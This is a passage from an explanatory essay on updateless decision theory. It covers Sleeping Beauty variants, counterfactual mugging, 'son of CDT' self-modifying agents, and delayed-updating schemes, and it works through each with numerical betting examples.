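Updating on the reading multiplies the agent's odds for X by 99. Counting the copies multiplies them by 99 again, because 99 times as many copies share the agent's reading if X is true, so the combined factor is 9,801. The second step is hard to give up, because an agent that cares about all the copies and treats their choices as tied to its own has to add up what they win. The agent therefore skips the first step and keeps its credence in X at 1/2. Accepting the original bet is then worth 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N, a loss of about $4.5N. The agent refuses any bet that risks more than $99 to win $1, as if its credence in X were 99%.

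The reading counts as self-locating information here because the universe is large enough to contain many copies of the agent, and some of their calculators show "true" and others "false" whether or not X holds. The fact that somebody has seen "true" therefore rules nothing out, and the agent learns from its own reading only which of the copies it is. In a small universe with a single calculator, the reading is a fact about the world. The agent then updates to 99%, has only one bet to count, and again bets no more than $99. The best argument for the scheme is that an agent that updates on facts about the world but not on self-locating ones bets at sensible odds without having to know how large the universe is.

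DiGiovanni points out that the repair depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that cares only about its own money counts only one bet, however many copies there are. If it also keeps its probability for X at 1/2, it won't risk even $2 to win $1 on a statement that a good calculator has just confirmed. To take that bet, it has to either update on the reading or judge its policy from before the reading, when it had a 99% chance of being one of the copies with a correct calculator.

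### Choosing without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* does not require an answer to what Beauty should believe. ("Anthropic" refers to reasoning from one's own existence.) It uses only the probabilities an outsider would assign to the possible worlds, Beauty's preferences, and the fact that she makes the same decision at each awakening.

Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. If she wants the total over all awakenings to be as large as possible, a policy of paying x is worth

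0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she pays anything up to £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average per awakening, the policy is worth 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.5 − x, and she stops at £1/2, as a halfer would. Nobody could work out her beliefs from the price. Selfish Beauties divide in the same way, depending on what they count as themselves. In Armstrong's account, one who identifies with a particular body pays up to £2/3, and one who identifies with whoever has her psychology pays up to £1/2.

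Her average also depends on whom she includes. If she averages over her awakenings and one other person, her limit is £4/7, and with a very large population it is close to £2/3. Armstrong connects this with a familiar problem for the self-sampling assumption, which is that its probabilities depend on the choice of reference class. Beauty has to choose whom to care about anyway, whereas the choice of a reference class can be criticized as arbitrary.

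For agents that are not exact copies, Armstrong introduces *linkings*, which are restrictions on the decisions two agents might jointly reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, "we will both do the same" is self-confirming, but "we will do opposite things" is not, because twins who believed it would both defect. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do likewise, and then maximises expected utility given the linking and the outsider's probabilities. Armstrong doesn't claim this is the ideal theory. Agents who differ may want different linkings, and the theory has no method of its own for dividing the gains between them.

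### Awakenings that differ in a detail

The repair works in Sleeping Beauty because the two tails awakenings are indistinguishable. In Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, a second fair coin determines whether Beauty finds a red slip of paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, or the reverse. If the original coin lands heads, she still sleeps through Tuesday.

Suppose she wakes and sees red. The two coins can land in four ways, and only one of them, heads with the blue slip on Monday, contains no red awakening. If she keeps the fact that a red awakening occurs, the other three each have probability 1/3, and two of them are tails. She would have reached the same figure if she had seen blue. So a rule that was supposed to leave heads at 1/2 moves it to 1/3 because of a colour that has nothing to do with the coin. If she also expects to answer the bet the same way on blue as on red, she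 values the $1 and $3 bet at +$0.33 and is double counting again. Actual awakenings nearly always differ in some detail like this.

Conitzer turns this into a sure loss. In his version, Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens, because some halfers dispute the figure of 1/3 in Titelbaum's case. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

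Sunday's bet is worth +1, so she takes it. When she then wakes in a white room, three of the four combinations remain, and in two of them Tuesday's room is the opposite colour. If she treats her choice here as evidence of her choice in a black room, accepting is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4. She therefore accepts every bet and loses 2 whether Tuesday's room is grey (22 − 24) or not (18 − 20), which makes the set of bets a Dutch book. The result is the same for halfers and thirders, since she wakes twice in every world. A CDT agent refuses the second kind of bet, because the agent would pay 24 for an expected return of 22.

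Under the prior, always accepting in white and black rooms has an expected value of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. Beauty's mistake is to rule out a black Monday followed by a grey Tuesday when she sees white, since that is the one case in which accepting in a black room costs her 24. If her choices in white and black rooms are correlated, her choice on seeing white is still linked to what she does in the case she ruled out. Yet she has updated on a fact about the world, that somebody wakes in a white room, and the only information she has left out is her own location.

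Beauty could insist that her choice in a white room is no evidence about what she does in black rooms. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) builds a convention of this kind into its definition of EDT, and finds that CDT and EDT then coincide in any game where the player cannot unknowingly face the same decision point twice. Conitzer thinks the convention is unreasonable here. If a brain scan had shown Beauty that a room's colour has no influence on how she decides, it would be strange for her to learn nothing about her choices in black rooms from her choices in white ones. He also gives a version with two women who share a bank account, which raises the same problem without memory loss.

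Choosing among whole policies, as the general rule for partial updatelessness requires, avoids the loss. In Titelbaum's case, a Beauty who sees red finds that the best policy is to accept only on blue, which is worth 2/3 × $1 = $0.67, compared with $0.33 for accepting on both. So she refuses. When she sees blue, she prefers the policy of accepting only on red, and refuses again. She ends up with $0, which is the right result by the prior, but each refusal was part of a policy of accepting on the other color, and she never does. She updates on one fact when she sees red and a different one when she sees blue, although each fact is compatible with there being another awakening at which she would update on the other.

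Beauty can avoid these problems by not updating on the colour either. But her reason would then be that the colour separates linked branches, which was already the test for whether an agent can safely update on a fact. The distinction between self-locating and worldly facts only approximates that test.

### The case for updating on self-location

DiGiovanni defends EDT with updating on self-location, the combination that loses in the original Sleeping Beauty bet. He discusses a Dutch book adapted from Briggs. In an illustrative version, a bet on Sunday wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and a bet at each awakening loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. A thirder who follows EDT values the first at +$1.50 and the second at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19 = +$1.67. She accepts both and loses $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

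He replies that what Beauty should do depends on whether she can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she has nothing to update on yet, sees that the two bets combined lose money, and commits to taking only the first. If she can't, she decides about the second bet after waking, when she has reason to think tails likely and is no longer deciding from Sunday's standpoint. The combined loss doesn't show that taking the second bet is a mistake. He takes the same view of counterfactual mugging.

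This repeats his argument from separate time-slices, which is less persuasive here. The agent facing Omega has learned how the coin landed, which its earlier self could not have known. Beauty, however, changes her betting odds after waking to exactly the experience she was certain on Sunday that she would have. A thirder will answer that she has learned something new, that she is awake now, but halfers and thirders already disagree about whether that is evidence about the coin.

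DiGiovanni also argues that agents who don't update can do just as badly, citing Conitzer's bets and a case of his own. Ten people sit in cubicles. On heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that, for example, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. You have a red jacket, you care only about your own money, and you do not update on having the jacket, because somebody was going to get one. You value the bet at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = +$2 and accept. But by the prior, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person. A thirder gives heads a probability of 1/11 and refuses. The halfer who counts only her own winnings never uses the evidence of the jacket, whereas the thirder with correlated copies used it twice.

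Finally, DiGiovanni argues that if EDT's counting of the copies is the reason not to update, then someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is right should update partway, and an altruist should believe something different from an egoist with the same evidence. He knows of no other subject on which beliefs should depend on values in this way. He also thinks there are ordinary grounds for updating. The probability that I observe x in world w is the probability that I exist in w, multiplied by the share of w's observers who observe x. This gives the self-sampling assumption if I was equally likely to exist in any suitable world, and the self-indication assumption if I was more likely to exist in worlds with more observers. An opponent can reject the second factor by saying that I could not have been any other observer, and DiGiovanni grants that this has some merit.

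These points count against the scheme as an account of what to believe, but much less as a rule for choosing. The weights that K supplies need not be the agent's beliefs. Beauty can believe that tails has a probability of 2/3 and still use 1/2 when comparing policies. She then has to explain why her choices should ignore what she believes, but so does any updateless agent.

### When the agent might be a simulation

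Self-locating uncertainty can also lead an agent that updates on everything to the updateless choice. Suppose that the predictor with the transparent boxes works by showing a full box to a simulated copy of the agent and watching what the copy does. An agent that sees the million cannot tell whether it is the copy. Let s be its probability that it is, and suppose that the copy cares how much the real agent gets. If the agent is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, and the real agent gets $1,000,000 where it would have got $1,000. If the agent is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. So taking one box is better by

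s × $999,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is positive whenever s is above 0.1%.

The right value of s depends on what the agent is going to do. If it takes one box, both the copy and the real agent see a full box, so s is 1/2 and the advantage of taking one box is $499,000. If it takes both, the copy sees a full box and the real agent finds an empty one. An agent that expects to take both boxes and sees the million must therefore be the copy, and the copy does better by taking one. In either case, a CDT agent takes one box without ignoring anything it has seen, because seeing the million doesn't prove that the million is really there.

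Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends. They treat predictors, twins and the like as parts of the environment whose behaviour is some function of the agent's policy, and look for self-locating beliefs under which CDT endorses the policy that is best by the prior. In their sense, CDT endorses a policy if an agent that expects to follow it expects no gain from acting otherwise. Some functions correspond exactly to a predictor that runs a fixed number of simulations and reacts to the results. If the function is merely continuous, such models can approximate it arbitrarily closely. If it is differentiable, the agent can do without the simulations and give more weight to being a part of the environment the more sensitively that part responds to small changes in its policy. With these beliefs, CDT always endorses the best policy.

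CDT may endorse other policies too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice with her memory wiped in between and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora does. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. CDT then endorses cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy and has an expected payoff of about 2.19. It also endorses defecting for certain, with an expected payoff of about 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy, with an expected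 payoff of about 1.68. CDT endorses even the worst policy because it approves any policy that a slight shift would not appreciably improve, and the expected payoff barely changes near its minimum.

Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT sometimes rejects the only best policy when the environment reacts in jumps, so that a tiny change of policy can cause a large change in the environment's behaviour. Their proof covers every theory of self-locating belief that gives some probability to being each exact copy of the agent that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

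The beliefs themselves are also unusual. Cooper and colleagues let an agent think it might be someone with different observations, since otherwise twins in differently coloured shoes would stop cooperating. Someone who can see that her shoes are brown would then give some probability to being her twin in black ones. Cooper and colleagues rule out beliefs that depend on the agent's utilities, so an agent cannot choose beliefs to suit a favoured act. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would hold these beliefs except to make CDT agree with the prior. DiGiovanni made the same complaint about halfers who use EDT.

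### An ordinary counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's story there is one agent and one coin, and "the coin landed tails" is a fact about the world. An agent that ignores only self-locating information still updates on this fact, so it refuses to pay, as an ordinary updating agent would. It also refuses to pay the driver once it is in the city, and it takes both transparent boxes if it is sure that it isn't a simulation. The scheme changes an agent's behaviour only where several copies or stages of it might exist, so it will suit people who find paying absurd but won't satisfy those who want the agent to pay.

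Anthropic decision theory gives a less definite answer, because Armstrong's definition does not say whether the outsider whose probabilities the agent uses has heard the result. An outsider who hasn't heard it gives heads a probability of 1/2, and the agent pays. An outsider who has heard it gives heads a probability of zero, and the agent refuses. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, which suggests that the outsider has not heard the result.

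If Omega makes its prediction by simulation, even an agent that updates on everything may pay. On heads, Omega has to find out what the agent would do on tails, so it tells a simulated copy that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. An agent that hears the request is equally likely to be the real one on tails or the copy on heads, so paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as before the toss. However, this requires Omega to lie to the copy, which Nesov's story rules out.

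The refusal also depends on the size of the universe, as the calculator reading did. Suppose the universe contains a great many copies of the agent, each with its own Omega and its own fair coin, and the agent cares about what all of them win. About half the coins land heads. The fact that somebody has seen tails rules nothing out, so an agent that sees tails learns only which copy it is. It therefore doesn't update on the result, and it pays, since for every copy that loses $100 another gains $10,000. Nesov blocks the many-worlds form of this reasoning by having the coin land tails in nearly all the worlds. Once it lands heads in less than 1/101 of them, the agent refuses again. The size of the universe made no difference to the odds at which the agent should bet in the calculator case, but here, given the same offer and evidence, the agent pays in a large universe and refuses in a small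 one.

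## Commitment from the beliefs held at a chosen moment

An agent that fixes K by time can use what it knows at a later moment, t0, when it gains the power to change how it decides, rather than its initial credences in any sense of that phrase. At t0 it works out which policy its decision theory and current beliefs recommend. It follows that policy from then on in every situation, not just in one kind of problem.

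Write P₀ for the agent's probabilities at t0. A CDT agent adopts the π that maximises

Σ P₀(o | do(adopt π)) · U(o),

and an EDT agent adopts the π that maximises

Σ P₀(o | adopt π) · U(o).

Each agent does π(e) if it later learns e. A cohesive agent only asks what it would have bound itself to do, but this agent actually binds itself at t0. If it follows CDT, it counts only the effects of that act.

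The resulting agent is usually called a *son of CDT* if a CDT agent wrote it, or a *son of EDT* if an EDT agent did. The name comes from discussions of AI systems that can write code. In the entry *Son of CDT* on Arbital, an online reference work, a CDT agent writes a new agent that it expects to face Newcomb's problem. The successor may be a separate program or the same agent with a new rule.

An adopted policy has to determine what the agent later does. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent that prepares for Omega's visit by paying $100 for an armed assistant, who will threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Once Omega has gone, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. If Omega foresees this, the agent finds the opaque box empty and ends up with $800, less than if it had hired nobody.

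DiGiovanni denies that a mere plan binds a later self, but makes an exception for an intention that is itself a decision and determines the later behaviour, because it leaves the later self nothing to decide. An agent adopting the scheme needs an intention of this kind. A program that can rewrite itself might manage this, though such self-modification is inherently risky, according to LessWrong.

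### Two predictors

Suppose t0 is 7 a.m. An early predictor examined the agent at 6 a.m., and a late predictor will examine it at 8 a.m. Each sets up its own Newcomb problem with an opaque box and the usual sums, and each is right 99% of the time. The early predictor knew that the agent would rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and predicted what the rewritten agent would do. The agent makes both choices at noon.

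At 7 a.m., a CDT agent sees that its policy will affect what the late predictor finds, so taking one box is the better policy against that predictor. The early predictor has already finished, so the agent applies the usual CDT reasoning to that predictor's boxes. The son of CDT therefore takes both boxes against the early predictor and one against the late predictor, which is also the conclusion given on Arbital.

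| Agent | Early predictor | Late predictor | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, unchanged | both, $11,000 | both, $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Son of CDT | both, $11,000 | one, $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Son of EDT | one, $990,000 | one, $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

A CDT agent would write a successor that takes both boxes against the early predictor and one box against everybody else, even though agents that always take one box get rich. The CDT agent expects to take both boxes against the early predictor, so it gives that predictor's million a probability of about 1%. By its estimate, a successor that always takes one box would earn $1,000,000 in total, not $1,980,000, and one that makes an exception for the early predictor would earn $1,001,000. The exception gains $1,000 whatever the probability of the early predictor's million.

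The son of CDT takes one box only if the prediction depends causally on the change. If a third predictor fills its box at 9 a.m. but relies entirely on the 6 a.m. examination, the son of CDT takes both boxes. According to Arbital, any agents that the son of CDT creates will keep the original date. This makes sense because the policy adopted at 7 a.m. also covers which agents to build, and no later date could do better according to the 7 a.m. probabilities.

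Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find the same difference in a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Someone who writes the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too, but someone who can change one program after the copying should make it defect, since that adds 1 to its payoff whatever the other program does. Suppose a CDT agent and a copy made at 6 a.m. both rewrite themselves at 7. Each treats the other's choice as beyond its influence, so their successors defect.

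The date also determines who can exploit the agent. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher can predict an AI system perfectly from its code and has developed a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The virus would also hurt the researcher, who therefore releases it only if quite sure the agent will pay. A CDT agent pays once the virus is out. If the researcher reads the code only after t0, a son of CDT refuses to pay, and the researcher never releases the virus.

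But suppose the researcher obtained the code at 6 a.m. and can work out what the agent will turn into. At 7, the agent assigns the release a probability q that it thinks it can't change. Its expected loss is $100 million × q if it pays and $150 million × q if it refuses, so it adopts a policy of paying. The researcher foresees this and collects the payment. The change therefore protects the agent only from people who haven't yet examined its code when it makes the change.

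### What an EDT agent passes on

An EDT agent at 7 a.m. doesn't know what either predictor will have put in its box, and its choice of policy is evidence about both. The son of EDT therefore takes one box each time. An unchanged EDT agent would do the same if the boxes were opaque. The change helps when the agent will learn information before choosing that would otherwise lead it to take both boxes.

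If the boxes are transparent, an EDT agent that hasn't modified itself takes both when it sees the million. A son of EDT that adopted its policy before looking takes only one, even against the early predictor. If the agent had already looked into the early predictor's box at 6:30 and seen the million, its successor would take both of that predictor's boxes. So an EDT agent ignores a correlation when it already knows the result at t0, whereas a CDT agent ignores a correlation that doesn't result from its own change.

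Soares and Fallenstein give an example where this knowledge costs an agent a lot of money. The agent is an AI system that trades stocks, and it thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who predicts the agent perfectly, will ask it for $100 million in two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the request. An EDT agent then reasons that paying means there is no scandal, and it pays.

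Before any request arrives, a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million, because the agent's policy doesn't affect the probability of a scandal. An EDT agent that changes itself before the request arrives therefore leaves a successor that refuses. If it changes itself only after reading the request, its successor pays. A CDT agent refuses at either time, so in this case only the EDT agent needs to change itself early.

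### Coins learned before and after the change

In counterfactual mugging, t0 can fall between the coin flip and the prediction. Suppose that the stakes are Nesov's and that at t0 the agent thinks the game is possible.

If the agent already knows at t0 that the coin landed tails, P₀ gives heads a probability of zero. Paying is then worth −$100, so both kinds of successor refuse. If the agent learns the result only later, heads still has a probability of one half when the agent chooses its policy. It doesn't matter when the coin landed, so a coin tossed a year ago and kept under a cup works as well as one still in the air.

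For the son of CDT to pay, Omega must also examine it after t0. If Omega has finished by then, a CDT agent thinks that its policy can't affect whether it gets the $10,000. It then sees only an even chance of losing $100 from a policy of paying, an expected loss of $50. An EDT agent treats its policy as evidence of what Omega predicted, so it still values paying at $4,950.

| Agent learns the result | Omega examines the agent | Son of CDT | Son of EDT |
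|---|---|---|---|
| before t0 | before or after t0 | refuses | refuses |
| after t0 | before t0 | refuses | pays |
| after t0 | after t0 | pays | pays |

### An early self with little time to compute

K can depend on how long the agent has been calculating, as with Soto's digit of pi. Some researchers argue that, given this dependence, a successor's policy is the same as an updateless policy chosen by a limited earlier self.

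Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the trillionth digit is odd, and the agent needs an hour to compute the digit. An updateless agent has to do some computing to choose a policy, but it can limit the part of itself that makes the choice to, say, one minute of computing. This part assigns a probability of one half each to odd and even. It picks a policy that maps the results of longer computations to acts, and one entry in that policy is "if the digit is odd, pay".

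Any such function can be written as a program that does the longer computations and then looks up the act. Conversely, any program the agent might run later is a way of responding to what it has computed by then. So when the limited agent chooses a policy, it is choosing which program to run when it has more time. An agent that rewrites itself at t0, expecting more computing power later, makes the same choice. Its successor is both a son of the earlier agent and its updateless version. An hour later, the successor finds that the digit is odd and pays.

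If this is right, an agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself becomes updateless relative to its earlier self without a new decision theory. But the two policies are the same only if the earlier self uses the same beliefs and decision theory in both descriptions. The updateless version keeps the exception for early predictors if the earlier self uses CDT, but not if it uses EDT. The argument is no reason to prefer either theory.

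It also doesn't specify how long the first computation should run. An agent given too little time may have such poor probabilities that it adopts a terrible policy, while an agent given ten hours already knows the digit and refuses. The choice is harder when several developers build AI systems that will bargain with one another. Each system may gain by committing before it has worked out what the others will commit to, so each developer has a reason to allow less thinking time than would otherwise be best.

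Reasons for accepting CDT are not obviously reasons for accepting its successor, son of CDT, whose behaviour is also harder to foresee. Someone who trusts CDT's decisions could reply that they should also trust its decision to replace itself. That seems right given that trust, but someone who thinks CDT mishandles the early predictor will find the same mistake in son of CDT, where it is permanent and costs $979,000 on average.

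### Beliefs worth fixing

An agent that judges policies by the beliefs it held before it knew anything may never recover from a bad prior. Suppose it starts out certain that every coin Omega uses is fair, but Omega's coins actually land tails 999 times in 1,000. The agent pays whenever the coin lands tails and loses 0.999 × $100 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $89.90 per game on average. No run of tails changes its policy, because its prior gave no probability to a biased coin. If the prior also covers mathematics, an agent that was once wrong about a calculation can keep acting on the error after discovering it.

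Choosing policies by EDT from everything one knows at t0 reduces this danger. The agent then adopts updatelessness for the situations it expects to meet. The son of EDT should do well in the predictor cases its parent anticipated, which is arguably all one can require of it. It keeps all the mathematics its parent had worked out by t0. The parent may also need to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should change itself, which would delay the change until its beliefs are better.

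But nothing in the scheme guarantees this delay. A policy can already specify how to respond to every later piece of evidence, so by its own probabilities an ideal Bayesian agent never gains by waiting, and it loses whenever it learns the result of a coin flip that its policy could have covered. The agent would therefore change itself as soon as it could, possibly when it was first switched on. It has a reason to wait only if it hasn't yet worked out a good policy or doesn't trust its own probabilities. A suitable prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent had become competent, but it isn't clear what such a prior would look like. The agent might also change itself repeatedly and end up with a policy that nobody can understand, since an EDT agent doesn't generally choose a successor that uses EDT.

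### Backdating the commitment

An agent that is unsure whether to become updateless might want time to think without losing the benefits of committing from its early beliefs. It could resolve now that, if it ever decides to become updateless, it will use today's probabilities rather than the ones it has when it decides.

Suppose an agent makes this resolution in January and expects to decide in June whether to become updateless. It learns in March that a coin landed tails, and in July Omega asks for $100. If the agent became updateless in June, it refuses if it uses its June probabilities but pays if it uses its January ones. Suppose also that in January it puts the chance of deciding for updatelessness at 60%, and that Omega will be able to foresee the decision. The resolution is then worth 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970, and it leaves the agent free to decide against updatelessness.

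This only works if the agent still follows the resolution in June. By then it knows the coin landed tails and could save $100 by using its current probabilities. If the resolution binds the agent, then in January it adopted the policy "pay if I come to favour updatelessness on reflection". Backdating is then ordinary commitment at t0 with one question left open. If the resolution doesn't bind the agent, the agent needs some reason to keep it in June, and DiGiovanni denies that there is one.

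The agent must also be able to reconstruct its January probabilities. Even that may not be enough if it hoped to cooperate with others who reasoned as it did in January, because by June they will all have learned different things and their choices may no longer be closely correlated.

### Is the date arbitrary?

If an agent can backdate its commitment to January, it might wonder why it shouldn't backdate it further. At fifteen, it would have made the same resolution if it had known about updatelessness, and the fact that it didn't looks like an accident. Perhaps it should act as though it had made the resolution then.

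The January agent has a good reason not to go back to its beliefs at age fifteen. It expects a policy based on its January beliefs to gain from coins whose results it doesn't yet know. Going back to fifteen would only add $100 payments on coins it knows landed tails, with no chance of a prize. An agent judges policies by the probabilities it has when it chooses, so no other date can look better to it.

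This explains why an agent choosing in January uses January's probabilities, but not why it should be choosing in January. Two agents could have the same evidence and values in July, yet one pays Omega because it changed itself in January, while the other refuses because it changed itself in June. This difference in their histories matters because, if Omega examined them in February and foresaw all this, the January agent had an even chance of $10,000 and the June agent had none. On the literal reading of Meacham's theory, timing could matter even to an agent that never had a chance to commit itself. Here the date matters because of something the agent did, though luck may have determined when it got the chance.

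This defence works better for EDT than for CDT. An EDT agent's commitment date marks what it knew when it chose, but a CDT agent's date also stops it from taking into account correlations that have nothing to do with timing. Suppose two teams on distant planets, with no contact between them, happen to write CDT programs that reason alike, and the programs are going to play a prisoner's dilemma. Neither program affects the other by rewriting itself, so both of their successors defect, however early the rewriting happens.

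## Updating after a delay

An agent that commits at t0 judges policies by its t0 beliefs from then on. It could instead judge them by the beliefs it held some time before the present, so that each new fact affects its comparison of policies only after a delay. Abram Demski discusses a scheme of this kind in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* and motivates it with two cases in which he thinks a fully updateless agent behaves badly.

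### The same coin every week

In the first case, Omega runs a counterfactual mugging on the usual terms, the coin lands tails, and the agent pays $100. A week later Omega returns and asks for another $100 based on the same toss, and it will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay after tails.

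The updateless agent never stops paying. Its prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so it values a policy of paying in week 500 at $4,950, just as in week 1. (Demski assumes the agent discounts later money, which keeps the total finite.) If the coin landed tails, the agent loses $5,200 a year and receives nothing. Demski suspects many people who would happily pay for the first few weeks would feel foolish by the hundredth, and even more foolish if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

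Some readers did not share this doubt. One was willing to keep paying for another fifty years. At one payment a week, that means losing $260,000 after tails or gaining $26 million after heads. Another pointed out that Omega might as well come once and ask for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already agree with him, and he came to prefer his second case.

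### Lizard World

Suppose the agent's prior gave it an even chance of ending up in Lizard World, where the lizards value updating for its own sake. They give a large reward to anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's in everything except the pursuit of this reward. The agent finds itself on Earth, where there are no lizards, and Omega asks it for $100. A policy of paying would forfeit the reward in Lizard World. If the reward is large enough, the updateless agent therefore refuses to pay, even though it knows it is on Earth and will never receive the reward.

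The lizards do not have to be likely. The calculation is the same as for the second being that one of Nesov's readers proposed, who rewards people for refusing Omega. At a probability of one in a thousand, a reward of $5 million is enough to make refusing the better choice, since refusing is then worth $5,000 and paying is worth about $4,945.

Demski concludes that it is misleading to say that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging, because this assumes that nothing else in the prior outweighs Omega's offer. That assumption would be reasonable for an agent whose prior describes only this puzzle. A realistic agent has to find out what situation it is in, so it needs a broad prior that gives some probability to many strange worlds. The Solomonoff prior, a much-discussed example, covers every world that a computer program could generate and favours those with shorter programs. An updateless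 agent with such a prior may spend its life obeying lizards that exist only in some of those hypothetical worlds.

A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that updating agents have the same problem. Someone might never eat apples because they think it likely that a God who never intervenes in the world rewards people after death for not eating them. Demski replied that evidence can at least lower an updating agent's probability for such a hypothesis, whereas an updateless agent's choice depends only on the prior probability of the lizards. This is a good reply in the case of the lizards, which the agent can see are absent, but a weaker one for a God who leaves no evidence, because both kinds of agent must then rely on their prior.

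Another reader suggested that for every world that rewards a behaviour, there may be another that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything cancels out. His doubt seems justified, since even a small imbalance can outweigh $4,950 if the rewards are large.

### Two conditions on learning

Write e(s) for everything the agent has learned by time s. Under the condition Demski calls *Eventual Learning*, the agent at time t finds the policy π that maximises

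Σ P(o | e(f(t)), π) · U(o),

and then does π(e(t)). Here f(t) is a time no later than t that moves forward as t does and eventually passes every date. In the terms of the general rule for partial updatelessness, K is whatever the agent knew at f(t), so every fact enters K in the end. The condition doesn't say how soon. With f(t) = t, it describes an ordinary updating agent. Demski has something slower in mind, because he wants an agent that meets Omega with a new coin each time to learn to pay.

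The delay doesn't slow ordinary learning, since the agent still applies its policy to everything it knows now. But waiting doesn't help an agent whose prior gave the truth a probability of zero, since updating can't raise that probability.

*Learning-UDT* is a stricter condition. For every time n, there must be a later time after which all the agent's acts are best according to the beliefs it held at n. Since n can be the beginning, the agent must eventually do what is best according to its original prior.

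If the weekly mugging uses the same coin toss every time, no agent can follow both its earlier and later beliefs. By its beliefs from before the toss, it should pay every week, but by its later beliefs, it should never pay. Using a fresh coin each week removes the conflict, because the agent's beliefs on any date leave the results of later tosses open, and by those beliefs it should pay from then on. The conflict returns in Lizard World if the lizards insist that the agent refuse every week.

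Learning-UDT therefore requires that an updateless agent's prior contain no links that matter forever. Demski imagines a critic who says that anyone adopting such a prior must either explain why reality contains no lasting links or be deluded. He concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that reality allows them. But he compares the restriction to an assumption made in studying how agents learn, that the world contains no deadly traps. Without that assumption, an agent could not rationally explore. He also suggests that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many such links at a time, which might supply part of the restriction without a further assumption. He says it is an open problem whether any prior is broad enough to learn from and still satisfies Learning-UDT.

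Eventual Learning avoids that problem by changing how the agent decides, and works with any prior. Demski doesn't fully endorse it as a requirement of rationality. He uses it mainly to show that updateless agents can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and in *Geometric UDT* he describes the earlier essay as mostly motivation.

### A delay of ten weeks

The simplest version of the scheme has a fixed delay of k weeks. In week t the agent uses its beliefs from the end of week t − k, or its original prior if it has not yet been running that long. Suppose Omega tosses a single coin in week 1 and tells the agent that it landed tails. Through week k, the agent judges policies by its beliefs from before the toss, so it pays. In week k + 1 it uses its beliefs from the end of week 1, which include the result, so it refuses from then on.

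With k = 10, the agent pays $1,000 after tails. After heads it would have received $100,000. By the prior, its behaviour is worth

0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $49,500.

If Omega tosses a fresh coin every week, the agent never stops paying, because the latest result is always too recent to be in K. An agent that learns in week 1 that it is on Earth stops taking account of the lizards in week 11 and begins to pay Omega on fresh coins. The delay therefore ends the payments that looked foolish and allows the ones that the lizards had prevented. However, the agent still refuses Omega for ten weeks to please the lizards. If the lizards reward only agents that refuse every week, these refusals would not have earned the reward anyway, because the lizards could foresee that the agent would start paying in week 11.

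The single coin has the awkward consequence that the agent's preference reverses over time. Before the toss, the agent values a policy of paying in week 11 at $4,950 and would pay up to that amount to bind itself to the policy. When week 11 comes after tails, it values the payment at −$100 and would pay up to $100 to escape the commitment. LessWrong illustrates this kind of reversal with people whose preference changes as rewards get closer. They much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but find $100 in a week as good as $200 in two weeks.

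The delayed agent's reversal is odder, because neither its values nor its evidence has changed. It learns nothing about the coin between week 10 and week 11, and it knew in week 1 when it would stop paying. Anyone who describes the change as learning has to explain why a fact that gave the agent no reason to refuse in week 10 gives it a conclusive reason a week later. Demski imagines a critic who says that such an agent has an incentive to make itself more updateless, and answers that nobody had proved that updateless agents would choose not to modify themselves. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched such results for several versions of the theory in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

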